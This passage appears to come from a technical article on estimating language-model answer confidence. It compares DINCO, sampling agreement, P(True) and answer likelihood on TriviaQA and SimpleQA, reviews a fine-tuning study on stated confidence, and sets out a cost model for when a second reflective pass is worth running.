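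In one example, GPT-4.1 answered that Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït was Mufti of Tunisia for 17 years, with a P(True) of 0.85. The right answer is three years. The model also gave 0.90 to "three years", 0.90 to "11 years" and 0.78 to "eight years". Dividing by the weighted total of 6.19 lowers its confidence in 17 years to 0.85/6.19 = 0.14. If two of the six answers (the original and five samples) were also 17 years, the final score would be (0.33 + 0.14)/2, or about 0.24.

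DINCO used five samples and five distractors, and the comparison gave sampling agreement ten samples.

| | TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B: AUROC | ECE | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1: AUROC | ECE | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.819 | 0.149 | 0.800 | 0.263 | 0.773 | 0.098 |
| P(True) | 0.817 | 0.240 | 0.644 | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.409 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.785 | 0.236 | 0.750 | 0.220 | 0.748 | 0.170 |
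| DINCO | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.786 | 0.089 | 0.762 | 0.088 |

On TriviaQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples used to measure agreement to 100, and agreement still performed worse than DINCO. More samples only make the estimate of agreement more precise. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, the standard error of the measured share falls from 0.14 with ten samples to 0.05 with 100. DINCO's distractors provide different information, because a model may always write the same answer and still accept other answers when it reads them.

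The SimpleQA results are less favourable to DINCO than the headline comparison with 100 samples suggests. Answer likelihood, which requires no extra compute, ranked answers slightly better than DINCO for both models. DINCO was much better calibrated for GPT-4.1 but only slightly better for Gemini, and a developer with graded answers could recalibrate the likelihood instead. The case for DINCO is weaker still without access to token probabilities, when the model lists the distractors itself and writes its confidence as numbers. DINCO's AUROC then fell to 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini, below ten-sample agreement.

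The count of ten also understates DINCO's computation, because the model has to generate each distractor and then rate it. For Qwen3 8B, DINCO took 32% more computation than ten plain samples. Asking for the rating straight after generating each distractor reduced the excess to 10%, with similar calibration. Multiple-choice self-assessment is simpler, but it can't show whether the model would have accepted each alternative separately. DINCO's division also relies on there being only one right answer, so it would probably do poorly on the MACE questions that have several, as agreement does.

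### Training agreement into a single number

Another option is to sample only during training and teach the model to state its confidence in a single response, as Cacioli did with Gemma 3 4B. The training set had 2,000 TriviaQA questions with ten sampled answers each, and the target confidence ran from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. The 20,000 answers only have to be generated once, which takes about as much compute as sampling ten answers for each of 2,000 user questions.

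Cacioli preregistered the plan and the criteria for ending the experiment. The planned version, which left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, failed under those criteria. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

Cacioli later added the version with all 2,000 questions, which reached an AUROC of 0.774, and presents it as exploratory. A control with the same answers but randomly shuffled confidences scored 0.501, so the gain didn't come from the training procedure or the answer format alone. Answers at 5% confidence were right 22% of the time and those at 95% were right 77% of the time, so the stated confidences were about 18 points too extreme in both directions. The lack of values in between reflects the training data, in which the model had got either none or all of the ten samples right for 85% of the questions.

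Cacioli compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples and concludes that the single number keeps about three quarters of the information. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were right, which requires the answer key. A deployed system can only count how many samples agree, so a wrong answer that appears in all ten would get the highest score.

Training also changed the answers. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on TriviaQA but rose from 54.2% to 77.4% on MMLU. The rise is hard to interpret because the trained model wrote its answers in a different format, and the control gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions. A developer adding a confidence score to an existing system would normally want its answers to stay the same. Someone who can train the model can also read its internal states, and the best classifier on those states ranked the original answers better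 without changing them.

### Does the pass pay for itself?

A second pass runs on every question but is useful only when it leads to a better decision about one of them. Likelihood is usually available already, so the pass should get credit only for the errors that likelihood would miss. Let Δm be the extra share of questions on which the pass catches an error, L the cost of an uncaught error, Δk the extra share of answers that someone has to check, h the cost of one check and c the cost of the pass per question. The pass pays for itself if

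$$L\,\Delta m > h\,\Delta k + c$$

Suppose a help desk answers 1,000 questions with GPT-6 Astra, and 100 of the answers are wrong. Each wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $20 in refunds and complaints, while having a person check and correct an answer costs $2. If a person checks the 150 answers with the lowest likelihood, they catch 50 errors. A reflective pass costs $26 for the 1,000 questions and ranks the answers somewhat better, so checking 150 of them catches 60 errors.

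| | Answers checked | Errors caught | Missed errors | Checks | Second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence score | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Likelihood | 150 | 50 | $1,000 | $300 | $0 | $1,300 |
| Reflective pass | 150 | 60 | $800 | $300 | $26 | $1,126 |
| Reflective pass, more false alarms | 250 | 60 | $800 | $500 | $26 | $1,326 |

In the third row, the second pass saves $174 compared with likelihood. It would break even if it caught two more errors than likelihood in 1,000 questions. In the last row, it catches the same 60 errors but flags another 100 correct answers, and the cost of checking them cancels the entire benefit. With numbers like these, the price of tokens hardly matters, and whether to run the second pass depends on how well it ranks answers.

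Token prices matter more when errors are rare or cost little. If either method catches ten extra errors per 1,000 questions with no extra checks, a reflective pass saves money only if a missed error costs more than $2.60, and a written confidence number only if it costs more than 12.5 cents. If the model makes a tenth as many errors and each method catches the same share of them, these thresholds rise to $26 and $1.25. Neither method is worth running for a trivia game in which a wrong answer costs almost nothing.

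Δm is the hardest quantity to estimate. Suppose the help desk grades all 1,000 answers and finds that the reflective pass caught 20 errors that likelihood missed, while likelihood caught 10 that the pass missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. Grading the answers at $2 each would cost $2,000, enough to run the reflective pass on about 77,000 questions.
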